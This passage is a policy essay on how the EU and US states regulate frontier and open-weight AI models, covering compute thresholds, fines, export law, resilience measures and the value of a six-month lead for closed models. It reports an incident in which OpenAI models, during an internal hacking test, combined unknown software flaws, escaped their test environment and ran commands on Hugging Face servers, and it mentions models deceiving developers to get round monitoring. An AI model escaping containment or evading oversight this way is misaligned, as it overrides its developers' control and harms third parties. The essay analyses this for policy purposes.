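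None of the states can refuse to let a company train or release a model. New York requires large developers to register before they operate there, by filing a statement that names their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs, but they do not need the state's permission.

The EU's powers are stronger. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that breaks the rules.

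The EU's fines are also much larger. At the revenue rate that Fortune reported for late November, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and a fine of three per cent of a year's revenue would be $1.5 billion.

### A hack outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested California's law. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an essay on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal test of their hacking skills when they combined several previously unknown software flaws, escaped the test environment and ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

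SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions suggest why it did not apply. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

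In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). So the law failed because its definition was too narrow, and legislators can change that. The state knew whom to regulate and could reach the developer, so the pessimists' premises had almost nothing to do with the failure.

### Published models from abroad

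On paper, the state laws reach well beyond the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, including practically every major frontier developer in the world. Publishing weights also counts as deployment, which the laws define as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

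The thresholds exclude many important foreign models. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took far too little compute to trigger the old export rule on weights. They are also outside all three state laws and below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds. The EU also exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some of its paperwork.

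California's law requires all developers that pass the compute threshold to report incidents, but it can fine only those that earn more than $500 million. A company that gives its best models away may well earn less. Even if it earned more, California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or money in the United States.

This gap will widen as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, someone could match a model that just crosses the states' threshold today with 10²⁵ operations next year and 10²⁴ the year after. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to keep the law's definitions aimed at the frontier. As the frontier advances, that probably means raising the threshold, which would leave out even more models with capabilities once considered dangerous. The legislature acknowledged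 in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

No one can use any of the four laws to retrieve a published model, even though one of them lets the Commission order a recall. *Beyond the Binary*, which compared rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

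A government can still pressure the companies that distribute foreign models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the United States should outlaw open models that fail safety assessments. Most people get such models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. The article compares the objection that a ban would leave only criminals with the models to the familiar argument against gun control.

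Stout replies that current American law is poorly suited to this. Americans need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List, but putting a Chinese developer on it does not stop anyone from downloading the developer's free model. Export rules generally exclude freely published software. The government's emergency economic powers exclude "informational materials", and courts relied on that exception when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

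Congress could pass a new law, so Stout's objections do not settle whether a ban would be useful. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of ordinary businesses and away from casual criminals. But people can copy a model, unlike a gun, so someone determined to get it would need only one foreign website. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that both Washington and Beijing had signalled plans to restrict open models. Joint action would achieve much more than an American ban, because most of the strongest open models come from China.

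### What the pessimists would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn would build on existing regulators and standards bodies. Their AI Frontiers essay also cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governs how countries use the sea, something none of them could keep from the others. They think agreed standards would help countries trust one another's AI. They doubt that controls on the newest chips and models would prevent much harm, since slightly older open models may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and military tasks.

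Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should limit how they use a technology when they cannot verify who has it. Two countries might agree, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. Each could watch for attacks instead of inspecting the other's models. The victim would still have to work out who was responsible, which is often difficult with cyberattacks. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

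Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and banks' checks to stop fraud. These defences work against any model, including a stolen or foreign one. If someone gets round one, others may still stop the attack.

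Resilience may also require spreading AI more widely. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that modified versions of open models are difficult to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Stout adds that a $200-a-month AI subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that free models may be the only affordable way to do it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has already open-sourced AI systems from a competition in automated cyber defence. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models, but the case for cheap defensive tools is still good.

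Stout would make the companies that sell access to models responsible for preventing abuse, because they can see suspicious accounts and payments before any regulator can. This is sensible, but it won't catch all abuse. Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach, so the company has to recognise patterns across thousands of accounts.

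### Too late to punish

Supporters of denial reply that these rules mostly act after the harm. They accept this for fraud, because police can catch some fraudsters, banks can repay victims, and legislators can learn from the failure. But they argue that acting afterward is unacceptable if one misuse could kill millions of people or if humans could permanently lose control of an AI system. The threat of prison does not deter a terrorist who expects to die, a bankrupt company cannot compensate a city, and a fine would not deter a runaway model.

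Horowitz and Kahn are less worried because they think it is still uncertain whether AI helps unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They point out that training more physicists also makes such weapons easier to build, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. The comparison is limited because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help a terrorist, while one published model can advise thousands of people at once after someone has removed its safeguards.

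The reply is a strong objection to relying only on punishment and limits on behaviour. It is a weaker objection to measures that build resilience, because many of them work before any harm occurs. For example, a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can stop a pathogen from being made, whichever model designed it.

A government can also regulate companies in advance by requiring approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs. This would need much stronger laws than the three states have passed, but few of the argument's premises count against it for developers the government can reach.

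Approval before release would come too late for a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as an OpenAI model did. Rules against that danger have to cover training and internal use. The three states have begun to do this by requiring reports on internal risks, but those reports rely on the company's own assessment.

### The value of six months

The best open models trail the leading closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the leading closed models are safe but open ones become dangerous, a six-month lead gives the closed models time to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy.

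How much this helps depends on how long a defence takes. If it takes d months to put in place and attackers get the capability L months after defenders learn of it, society is exposed for:

max(0, d − L) months

With a six-month lag, a software flaw that takes two months to fix causes no exposure. A defence that takes 18 months leaves 12 months of exposure, compared with 18 without the lag. Extending the lag by another month shortens that exposure by a month but makes no difference for the software flaw.

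The formula assumes that defenders start work when the capability first appears. If a company discovers that its new model can break into power stations but tells nobody, the utilities lose most of the benefit of the lag. A policy of delay therefore needs early warnings and should give trusted defenders early access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Six months is enough to repair important software, improve the screening of DNA orders and tell hospitals what to expect, but it is too short for most legislation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect in January 2027. In those 19 months, open models could catch up with the frontier of June 2025 and then advance for another year. Even the first Covid-19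 vaccines, developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval.

Delay can also encourage the competition it is meant to slow. Stout cites research on a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

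Delay does not help much if attackers keep an advantage even after defenders have had time to prepare. It also offers no protection if the leading developer loses control of its newest model, because that danger begins before anyone else has a copy.
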